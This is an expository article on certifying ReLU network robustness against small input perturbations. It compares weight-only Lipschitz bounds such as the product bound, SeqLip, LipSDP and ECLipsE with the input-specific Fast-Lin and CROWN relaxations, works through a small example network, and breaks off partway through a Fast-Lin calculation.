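# Certifying ReLU networks input by input: Fast-Lin, CROWN and related relaxations, compared with bounds from the weights alone

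## What does it mean to certify a ReLU network at one input?

Robustness certification is the part of neural network verification that deals with small changes to an input. An image classifier may label a picture correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have studied these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, in deep networks since Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input.

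Such a proof can use the weights alone, or it can also use the actual input. The first approach bounds how strongly the network reacts to any change of any input. The simplest bound of this kind, the product bound, multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each layer. The second approach, used by the algorithms Fast-Lin and CROWN, works out what values each neuron can take near that input. Both approaches rest on the same few definitions.

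### Networks, margins and distances

Each layer of a fully connected ReLU network multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry z of the result. The value z before the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

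Certification at an input x0 uses the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), the difference between the scores of the predicted class c and a rival class j. The margin is positive at x0, and j outscores c wherever it is negative. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, treats the margin as a network output by replacing the last weight matrix with a single row, the weights of class c minus those of class j. This gives tighter bounds than handling the two scores separately, because the perturbation that lowers f_c most may not be the one that raises f_j most. With ten classes there are nine margins at each input, and the certified radius is the smallest of the nine resulting radii.

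The distance between two inputs depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. The ℓp ball of radius ε around x0 contains all inputs within ℓp distance ε of x0. In two dimensions the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ1 ball a diamond. Radii in different norms are not comparable. For a 784-pixel MNIST image of a handwritten digit, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1.

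Certifying a network at an input x0 means proving that every input within distance ε of x0 receives the same class as x0. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls this property ε-classification robustness.

### The minimum adversarial distortion, from above and from below

The minimum adversarial distortion r0 is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification of x0. It is also the largest certificate anyone could prove for that input, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in the CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

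An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by numerical optimisation. If it finds one at distance d, then r0 is at most d. A failed attack gives no bound on r0, since a better search might succeed. A certifier proves that r0 is at least some radius r, called the certified radius, so if an attack has found an example at distance d, r0 lies between r and d.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's certified radius and the best attack with the exact minimum distortion on networks small enough to compute it, using the solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in *Reluplex* (2017). On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, averaged over 100 test images with a random target class for each, Fast-Lin certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309, the exact distortion was 0.07765, and the best attack succeeded at 0.0806. The certified radius was therefore only two fifths of the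 exact value, while the attack exceeded it by about 4%. With a third layer, the figures were 0.0229, 0.06824 and 0.08114. On these two tiny networks, tested in 2018, most of the gap between the certificate and the attack was due to the certificate. Reluplex was infeasible on the larger networks in the same paper, so there we know only that the exact distortion lies between the two bounds, not which bound is closer to it.

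A certifier is *sound* if there are never adversarial examples within the radius it returns. Soundness distinguishes a certificate from an estimate such as CLEVER, an earlier robustness score based on sampling. On the two-layer network, CLEVER gave 0.0428, which is closer to the true radius than Fast-Lin's figure, but the score comes with no proof and could exceed r0 on another input.

A verifier is *complete* if it always either produces an input that violates the specification or proves that there is none (Soltanalian, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, 2026). Fast-Lin and CROWN are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify a radius, the network may still be robust at that radius.

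Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints zero for every network is sound, because a ball of radius zero contains only x0. Weng and colleagues therefore ask for a *non-trivial* bound, meaning one greater than zero, and add that it should be reasonably close to r0. In practice people use the term more loosely. In their comparison of methods, Zhang and colleagues do not call the product bound non-trivial, though its radii are positive, if often tiny.

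Most certifiers check whether the lower bound on the margin is positive throughout a ball of fixed radius ε. Weng and colleagues use this check in a binary search for a certified radius, raising ε when the bound is positive and lowering it otherwise.

### The worst case of a linear function

One formula turns up in every method that follows the input through the network. Suppose the margin were simply linear, g(x) = w·x + b. Its smallest value over the ℓp ball of radius ε around x0 is

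w·x0 + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. By definition it is the largest value that w·v can take when v has ℓp size at most 1, so the formula is little more than the definition multiplied by ε. What the worst perturbation looks like depends on the ball:

| Ball | Worst perturbation of size ε | Loss | Loss for w = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight | ε‖w‖₁ | 7ε |
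| ℓ2 | moves straight against the direction of w | ε‖w‖₂ | 5ε |
| ℓ1 | spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight | ε‖w‖_∞ | 4ε |

The maximum is the same expression with a plus sign. Computing the norm takes only a sum of absolute values, a Euclidean length or a largest absolute entry, so no optimisation software is needed. For a linear classifier, the formula also gives the exact minimum adversarial distortion, ε = g(x0)/‖w‖_q, which is where the minimum margin reaches zero. The difficulty of certifying a ReLU network therefore comes entirely from the ReLUs.

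### Three kinds of neuron

A ReLU has a kink at zero, but a given neuron's pre-activation z may never come near zero. Let l and u be pre-activation bounds, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the ball. Weng and colleagues sort neurons by the signs of l and u.

- If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on. Its output equals its input.
- If u ≤ 0 it is always off and contributes nothing.
- If l < 0 < u it is unstable: on for some perturbations, perhaps, and off for others.

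Neurons that are always on or always off across the ball behave linearly there. If every neuron did this, the whole network would be linear on the ball and the dual-norm formula would be exact. A certifier has to approximate the unstable neurons or split them into cases.

The sorting depends on ε, since a larger ball makes more neurons unstable, and on how accurate l and u are. In the first layer, the dual-norm formula gives l and u exactly because the pre-activations are linear in x. In deeper layers, one usually has only estimates, and a poor estimate can make a neuron count as unstable even though it never switches.

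### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a single output, the margin:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y1 = a1 + a2 and y2 = a1 − a2 − 0.25
- g = ReLU(y1) + 2 ReLU(y2) − 1

At x0 = (1, 0) both z1 and z2 equal 1, so y1 = 2 and y2 = −0.25. The second term of the margin is zero, and g = 2 − 1 = 1.

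Now suppose both inputs can move by up to ε. The weights of z1 are (1, 1), with ℓ1 norm 2, so by the dual-norm formula z1 ranges over [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]. The same holds for z2. If ε is at most 0.5, neither can go negative, so both neurons are always on. Their ReLUs then have no effect, and the second layer can be written directly in terms of the inputs as y1 = 2·x1 and y2 = 2·x2 − 0.25. y1 stays positive. y2 ranges over [−0.25 − 2ε, −0.25 + 2ε], so its neuron is always off for ε up to 0.125 and unstable beyond that.

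In the two remaining cases, y2 is either off, which gives g = 2·x1 − 1, or on, which adds the positive amount 2·y2 to g. So g ≥ 2·x1 − 1 everywhere in the ball, and the smallest value of 2·x1 − 1 there is 1 − 2ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.5, so the classification cannot change.

The input (0.5, 0) gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion. Both first-layer neurons output 0.5, so y1 is 1, y2 is −0.25, and the margin is exactly 0. Any smaller x1 makes the margin negative; at (0.49, 0) it is −0.02. This upper bound matches the certified lower bound, so the exact ℓ∞ distortion is 0.5. In this example the distortion is also 0.5 in ℓ1 and ℓ2, because moving to (0.5, 0) changes only one coordinate and the weight vector (2, 0) has the same length in all three norms.

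### Why exact answers are costly

The example took two cases because only one of its four neurons was unstable. Katz and colleagues observe that with n ReLUs to split, a naive solver can create 2^n sub-problems. Their solver splits a neuron only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many ReLUs. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. In 2017 these networks were an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but Weng and colleagues report that the solver could take hours on a single data point. Later exact verifiers using branch and bound handle far larger networks, but the number of sub-problems can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

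Verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues claimed this result, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. Membership in NP requires a short piece of evidence for every "yes". Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the offending input, but did not show that its coordinates have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is on or off, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. It follows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. The original hardness proof used real-valued inputs to represent true and false without properly confining them to two values. Sälzer and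 Lange fixed this and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Strictly, the problem in NP is whether an adversarial example exists. Wurm shows that the opposite question, whether the network is robust at the given input, is in co-NP for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. His argument does not cover ℓ2, because a Euclidean ball adds a quadratic constraint, so the system left after guessing the neuron states is no longer linear. Wurm also gives polynomial-time reductions from the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ problems to every other ℓp norm, so Euclidean certification is no easier.

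Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius r within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true radius r0 for ℓ1 perturbations on every network with n neurons. Here o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof encodes set cover, the problem of picking as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Each set becomes an input, initially 0, and each element becomes a hidden neuron connected to the sets that contain it. The output becomes positive only when the chosen sets contain every element. Choosing a set means raising its input to 1 or nearly 1, which adds about 1 to the perturbation's ℓ1 norm. The smallest adversarial perturbation is then essentially the size of the smallest cover, and set cover has a known limit of this logarithmic form. The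 growth remains logarithmic for the network with real-valued inputs, but the constant in front of ln n may be slightly too large, because n counts elements in the set-cover theorem and this network needs further neurons for the sets and for the maxima and minima in the construction.

The later paper *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and one can verify it by checking them all. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that a standard logic problem called 3SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm, this brute-force method is essentially the best possible. It may be feasible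 for a shallow network with five inputs, but not for one that takes 784 pixels.

These results concern the worst case, but a July 2026 technical report by Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not depend on weights lining up exactly. He adds small random noise to every weight and bias of an adversarially chosen network. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, exact verification still does not become fast on average over the noise, even for one hidden layer. His networks encode logical formulas so that the gap between the safe and the unsafe answer grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate, so a small enough constant noise level almost never flips the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify, and nothing in the other proofs implies it.

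Most certifiers therefore give up completeness but keep soundness. They return a radius below r0, with no general guarantee on how far below. Computing the tightest bound from the weights alone is also hard. That bound uses the network's global Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all inputs. Froese and colleagues show that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it is NP-hard with two or more.

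## How is a robustness bound computed from the weights alone?

A certificate can use any upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. An overestimate makes the certified radius smaller, but the certificate remains valid. The product bound is the easiest upper bound to compute. Szegedy and colleagues used it in their 2013 paper, and the later weight-only methods are meant to improve on it.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

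To compute the bound, we follow the difference between two inputs through the network. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns a vector a into Wa + b. The bias is the same for both inputs and cancels, so a difference Δa becomes WΔa. The vector WΔa is at most ‖W‖ times as long as Δa, by the definition of the operator norm.

The ReLU that follows cannot lengthen the difference. Where both pre-activations are positive, the gap between them stays the same. Where both are negative, it disappears. Where one is positive and one negative, it shrinks, because the ReLU raises the negative value to zero. The ReLU is therefore 1-Lipschitz: its Lipschitz constant is 1. For a network f with weight matrices W₁ to W_N, this gives

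‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_N‖ × … × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − x′‖.

The argument works in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, as long as you use the same norm throughout. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the result the trivial bound in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives a corresponding bound for networks whose layers branch and merge instead of forming a chain.

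Each factor is quick to compute. In ℓ∞ the operator norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. In ℓ2 it is the largest singular value, which programs often estimate by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so a strict proof needs either a full singular value decomposition or an allowance for the remaining error.

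### From a constant to a radius

Suppose L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the margin g. The margin can fall by at most Lε within distance ε of x0, so it stays positive as long as ε is below the certified radius, g(x0)/L.

The main attraction of weight-only bounds is that L depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once and used for every input. Each input then needs only a single forward pass to compute g(x0). Once L is known, certifying 10,000 test images takes about as much work as classifying them.

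With several classes, L can be computed in two ways. Weng and colleagues replace the last weight matrix by the difference of two of its rows and compute a separate constant for each pair of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, all of which share the norms of the earlier layers. The other way is to compute one constant for the whole score vector, which introduces a factor of √2. If the score vector can move by at most Lε in ℓ2, the margin falls most when the predicted class loses Lε/√2 and its rival gains Lε/√2. The margin then falls by √2·Lε, so the radius is g(x0)/(√2·L). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, adding √2·εL to every rival's score, and credit it to an earlier method called Lipschitz-Margin Training. With the product bound, separate constants never give a smaller radius, because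 the norm of the difference of two rows is at most √2 times the spectral norm of their matrix.

There are also two ways to compute an ℓ∞ radius. The direct way uses row-sum norms in every layer, and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula. With this method, if one constant L covers all the scores, the factor is 2 instead of √2, because each score can move by the full Lε. The indirect way computes an ℓ2 radius and divides it by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, because changing every coordinate by r makes a perturbation of Euclidean length r√d. For an MNIST image, √d is 28.

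Dividing by 28 shrinks the radius considerably, but it happens only once. The row-sum norm of a matrix with m columns can be up to √m times its spectral norm, and the direct route may incur that factor at every layer. Neither route always gives the larger radius, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the larger one.

### The example network

The first two weight matrices of the example network both have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the last has the single row (1, 2). The output is already a margin, so the bound needs no extra factor.

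The row-sum norms are 2, 2 and 3, and their product is 12. The margin at x0 is 1, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 1/12, or 0.083. The spectral norms are √2, √2 and √5, and their product is 4.47, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.224. Dividing by √2, because the network has two inputs, gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.158. The exact distortion is 0.5 in both norms, so the better of the two ℓ∞ bounds is a little under a third of the true radius.

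A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant could close only part of this gap in ℓ∞ and none of it in ℓ2. At the input (1, 0.5) all four neurons are on, and the margin there is 2·x1 + 4·x2 − 1.5. Its weight vector (2, 4) has Euclidean length 4.47, which equals the product of the spectral norms, so the ℓ2 product bound is already the true global constant. In ℓ∞ the true constant is 2 + 4 = 6, half the row-sum product, but even this would certify only 1/6, or 0.167. A global constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, whereas at x0 the margin changes at a rate of only 2 in ℓ∞.

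### Switching neurons on and off: SeqLip

On most networks the product bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, so it can be improved. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for deep networks with a single input. The proof constructs a network that divides the input line into pieces, one for each true/false assignment of n logical variables. The slope on each piece is proportional to the number of two-variable clauses that the assignment satisfies. Finding the steepest piece therefore solves MAX-2SAT, a known hard problem, and approximating its slope to within any factor below 22/21 is also hard.

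The better upper bounds are easiest to compare on a function with one input and two neurons:

h(x) = ReLU(2x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂).

The incoming weights (2, 1) have length √5 and the outgoing weights (1, −1) have length √2, so the product bound is √10, or 3.16. The actual slope of h is 2 when only the first neuron is on, −1 when only the second is on, 1 when both are on and 0 when neither is. Some biases produce the slope 2, so 2 is the smallest constant valid for all biases.

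Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proposed SeqLip, which starts from this kind of enumeration. At any input where no neuron is exactly at its kink, the slope of a ReLU network is a matrix product W_N·D_{N−1}·…·D₁·W₁, where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The product bound takes the norm of each W separately, whereas SeqLip keeps neighbouring matrices together and searches for the on/off pattern that maximises the norm of their product. For h this means maximising |2s₁ − s₂| with s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, which gives 2.

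With more hidden layers, searching over all the on/off patterns at once is hopeless. SeqLip therefore uses the singular value decomposition to split each middle matrix into two halves, which leaves one factor for each hidden layer. It maximises each factor separately and multiplies the results. The product is a valid upper bound if every maximum is exact, but a layer with m neurons has 2^m patterns, so wide layers require a heuristic search. A search that misses the worst pattern returns too small a number, so the resulting SeqLip value is only an estimate and should not be used for certification. For this reason, Shi and colleagues describe SeqLip's bounds as not guaranteed, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, leave it out of their comparison.

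### Using the sign of the change: LipSDP

The product bound relies on a single fact about the ReLU. If the pre-activation changes by Δz, the output changes by some Δa with |Δa| ≤ |Δz|. A function that flips the sign of the change would satisfy this too. The ReLU never does, because it is non-decreasing: Δa always lies between 0 and Δz. One can write this as a quadratic inequality,

Δa·(Δa − Δz) ≤ 0.

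Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) built LipSDP on this inequality. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for a number F and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

‖Δx‖² − F‖W₂Δa‖² + Σ λᵢ·Δaᵢ·(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0, where Δz = W₁Δx,

for all vectors Δx and Δa, including pairs that no ReLU could produce. For the pairs that ReLUs do produce, every term of the sum is zero or negative. The first two terms must then be non-negative by themselves, so ‖W₂Δa‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖²/F. Since W₂Δa is the change in the output, 1/√F bounds the Lipschitz constant.

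For h, the multipliers λ₁ = 1/2 and λ₂ = 1 with F = 1/4 satisfy the condition. The left-hand side simplifies to

(Δx − (Δa₁ + Δa₂)/2)² + Δa₂²/2,

which is a sum of squares and so never negative. The resulting bound is 1/√(1/4) = 2, the best possible without knowing the biases.

In general a computer has to find the multipliers. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, so the condition is equivalent to a symmetric matrix having no negative eigenvalues. The entries of this matrix are linear in F and the λᵢ, so maximising F under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with reliable solvers. A deeper network requires one sum of slope inequalities for each hidden layer and a larger matrix. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out, so LipSDP generally gives an upper bound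 on the Lipschitz constant rather than its exact value.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has only one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. LipSDP-Network was meant to be the tightest, but later researchers found a counterexample in which its result is smaller than the true constant, so Xu and Sivaranjani treat only the Neuron and Layer versions as valid.

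The difficulty with LipSDP is the amount of computation it needs. With n hidden layers of m neurons, the matrix has about nm rows and the program has about nm unknowns. Xu and Sivaranjani put the running time on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16.

### Cheaper ways to get part of the gain

Rescaling neurons can provide some of LipSDP's advantage without semidefinite programming. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but can change the product of its norms. Kuang and colleagues show that a bad choice of scale can make the product bound of any network arbitrarily large, while LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound for every scale. For h, dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by √2 and multiplying its outgoing weight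 by √2 lowers the product bound from 3.16 to 3.

Kuang and colleagues searched for good scales on an MNIST network with three weight layers and hidden layers of 100 neurons. The product bound for its ten scores was 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. For an image with a margin of 5, these constants give a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.13 with the plain product, 0.16 after rescaling and 0.20 with ECLipsE, measured on the normalised pixel values that the network receives.

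Another option is the loop transformation, which *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places between the product bound and LipSDP. It splits the activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For the ReLU this is ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear parts of neighbouring layers combine into a single matrix, so positive and negative weights can cancel before one takes the norm, and the remainder has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. With one hidden layer the bound is

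½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For h this is 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08. That is already close to LipSDP's 2, and it takes nothing beyond matrix norms.

### One layer at a time: ECLipsE

ECLipsE reduces the cost of LipSDP by breaking its large matrix condition into one small condition per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani begin with the identity matrix, M₀ = I. At hidden layer i they choose a diagonal matrix Λᵢ of multipliers and compute

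Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ,

making sure that all eigenvalues of Mᵢ remain positive. After the last hidden layer, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N·M_{N−1}⁻¹·W_Nᵀ.

Kuang and colleagues explain that this works because each Mᵢ defines a way of measuring differences at layer i, namely ΔaᵀMᵢΔa, and the recursion ensures that this quantity never grows from one layer to the next. The product bound passes on only the maximum length of the difference, while ECLipsE passes on an ellipsoid that also records the directions in which the difference may be long.

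For any fixed set of multipliers, the small per-layer conditions hold exactly when LipSDP's large condition does. However, LipSDP can choose all the multipliers together, whereas ECLipsE picks each Λᵢ with a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer's weights but not those of later layers. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It uses one multiplier per layer, equal to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ. Both versions give guaranteed upper bounds, since any multipliers that satisfy the conditions are enough for a proof.

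ECLipsE-Fast can be run by hand on the example network. W₁W₁ᵀ is 2I, so the first multiplier is 1 and M₁ is ½I. Then W₂M₁⁻¹W₂ᵀ is 4I, so the second multiplier is ½ and M₂ is ¼I. The last step gives 4 × (1² + 2²) = 20, and the bound is its square root, 4.47. This equals the product bound, as it must, because the product bound is exact on this network.

Xu and Sivaranjani used a laptop to compare the methods on networks with random weights, four inputs and one output. The table shows their results for 20 layers of 80 neurons alongside the bounds for h.

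| Method | Bound for h | Bound for the random network | Time on the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3.16 | 4.02 | not reported |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 | 3.54 | 0.05 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.08 | 3.53 | 125 s |
| ECLipsE | 2.00 | 3.08 | 28 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2.00 | 3.08 | 303 s |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosens the bound very little here. It saves more time on deeper networks, because running time grows only linearly with the number of layers. For n layers of m neurons, it is of order nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. At 30 layers, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes, while ECLipsE took 43 seconds. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. On 50-layer networks, it took 23 minutes with 200 neurons per layer and exceeded the 30-minute limit with 300, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000.

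The improvement over the product bound is moderate. With 80 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound was 77% of the product bound at 20 layers and 56% at 100 layers, where the certified radius therefore grows by a factor of only 1.8. Wider networks gained less. At 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 62% of the product bound with 20 neurons per layer and 91% with 1,000. These networks had random weights, which may not be typical, but the trained MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues falls in the same range, at 67%. The comparison also includes CPLip, which appears to give the tightest bounds, but its values are almost exactly half those of LipSDP-Layer on every network, which looks more like a missing factor of two than a better bound.

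EP-LipSDP turns LipSDP's semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). That optimum can be hard to reach in practice. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the eigenvalue-based program LipDiff returned a bound 1.7 times the product bound on the random network in the table and 156 times the product bound at 30 layers, which makes it useless there.

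LipSDP and ECLipsE both bound the ℓ2 constant, so an ℓ∞ radius still requires the division by √d. Both also ignore the biases. If b₁ and b₂ are zero, h is ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but LipSDP still returns 2. Kuang and colleagues describe a method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) that wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce the remaining looseness.

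*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead uses a chosen input as well as the weights. It runs a similar recursion, but replaces the slope range from 0 to 1 with a narrower range for each neuron, valid only in a ball around that input. For instance, a neuron that stays on throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 1. The bounds become much tighter on small balls, but each input requires a separate calculation.

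## How do Fast-Lin and CROWN compute a bound at a given input?

A weight-only bound limits how fast the margin can change. Fast-Lin and CROWN instead construct a linear function of the input that stays below the margin throughout the ball around x0. The dual-norm formula gives the smallest value of that function over the ball. If this value is positive, the network assigns every input in the ball the same class as x0.

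To build the linear function, both algorithms replace every unstable ReLU with straight lines. These lines depend on the pre-activation bounds l and u, which are known exactly only in the first layer. The algorithms therefore compute the bounds one layer at a time, using those of the earlier layers, and treat the margin as the last layer.

### Two parallel lines around an unstable neuron

Only the unstable neurons need an approximation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, Weng and colleagues use

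u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph cannot rise above this line between those points. The lower line is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. Its slope is between 0 and 1, so it is below zero when z is negative and below z when z is positive.

The vertical gap between the lines is the same everywhere, u|l|/(u + |l|). For example, with l = −0.75 and u = 0.25, the slope is 0.25 and the gap is 0.1875. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero has a gap close to zero and loosens the bound very little. For a range of fixed width, the gap is largest when zero lies in the middle, where it is a quarter of the width.

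### Choosing a line by the sign of the weight

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a bias. To bound it from below, we bound each term from below. If the weight is positive, we replace the ReLU's output with its lower line. If the weight is negative, the term is smallest when the output is largest, so we use the upper line. For an upper bound on the margin, we swap the two lines.

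For example, if z lies between −1 and 3, both lines have slope 0.75. In a lower bound, 2·ReLU(z) then becomes 1.5·z, and −2·ReLU(z) becomes −1.5·(z + 1).

After this replacement, the bound is linear in the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting these sums and collecting terms gives one combined weight for each neuron in the previous layer, so the bound is again a weighted sum of ReLUs. The same replacement then applies, now using the signs of the combined weights. This procedure, called back-substitution, repeats until only the input is left.

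No step can raise the expression, so the final linear function is at most the margin at every input in the ball. This depends on l and u being valid, because if some input in the ball gave a pre-activation outside its bounds, the lines might not enclose the ReLU there.

### The recursion and the closed-form bound

Let the network have m layers with weight matrices W₁ to Wₘ and biases b₁ to bₘ, where the last layer outputs the margin. For each hidden layer k, let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with the entry

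- 1 for a neuron that is always on,
- 0 for a neuron that is always off,
- u/(u − l) for an unstable neuron.

Back-substitution in Fast-Lin then amounts to multiplying matrices from the output towards the input:

Aₘ₋₁ = Wₘ·Dₘ₋₁, and Aₖ₋₁ = Aₖ·Wₖ·Dₖ₋₁ for k = m−1 down to 1,

with D₀ equal to the identity matrix. The entries of Aₖ say how strongly the bound depends on each pre-activation in layer k, and A₀ contains the weights on the input itself.

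The upper lines also contribute a constant, because they do not pass through the origin. Let hₖ be the vector that contains l for every unstable neuron with a negative entry in Aₖ, and 0 for every other neuron. The linear function below the margin is

A₀·x + bₘ + Σ Aₖ·(bₖ − hₖ),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. By the dual-norm formula, its smallest value over the ℓp ball of radius ε is

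A₀·x0 + bₘ + Σ Aₖ·(bₖ − hₖ) − ε‖A₀‖_q.

To get an upper bound on the margin, one adds the norm term instead of subtracting it and puts l into hₖ where the entry of Aₖ is positive. The matrices Aₖ stay the same, because the two lines around each ReLU have the same slope. Weng and colleagues say they chose parallel lines to avoid computing these matrices twice. In 2018, Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program.

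The norm ‖A₀‖_q replaces the Lipschitz constant used in the product bound. Fast-Lin takes this norm only once, after multiplying all the matrices together. Positive and negative weights can cancel in that product, and neurons that are always off drop out of it.

### Pre-activation bounds and the search over the radius

The formula works for any neuron, not only for the margin. To bound the pre-activations of layer k, Fast-Lin treats that layer as the output of a shorter network and applies the formula to each of its neurons, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. It starts with the first layer, where the bounds are exact because there are no ReLUs to replace. These bounds determine D₁, which the formula then uses to bound the second layer, and so on up to the margin.

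Going back to the input each time takes more work than passing ranges from one layer to the next, but it gives tighter bounds. In the example network at x0 = (1, 0), both a1 and a2 range over [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε] when ε is at most 0.5. If we use only these two ranges, y2 = a1 − a2 − 0.25 could lie anywhere within 4ε of −0.25, because a1 could be at its largest while a2 is at its smallest. Back-substitution cancels the x1 terms and gives y2 = 2·x2 − 0.25, which stays within 2ε of −0.25, a range half as wide.

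This computation applies to one value of ε. A larger ball widens the ranges, which changes the slopes and may make more neurons unstable, so there is no simple formula for the largest radius with a positive bound. The binary search for that radius has to recompute every layer's bounds at each new ε. Stopping the search early gives a smaller but still valid certificate.

The bounds on the hidden layers at a given ε do not depend on the rival class, so checking nine margins at that ε means computing those bounds once and using a different last row for each rival.

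### Fast-Lin on the example network

With ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞, z1 and z2 in the first layer both range over [0.5, 1.5], so both neurons are always on and D₁ is the identity. In the second layer, y1 ranges over [1.5, 2.5], so it is always on, while y2 ranges over [−0.75, 0.25], so it is unstable. The slope for y2 is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25, so D₂ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.25.

The last layer has weights (1, 2), and back-substitution gives

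- A₂ = (1, 2)·D₂ = (1, 0.5),
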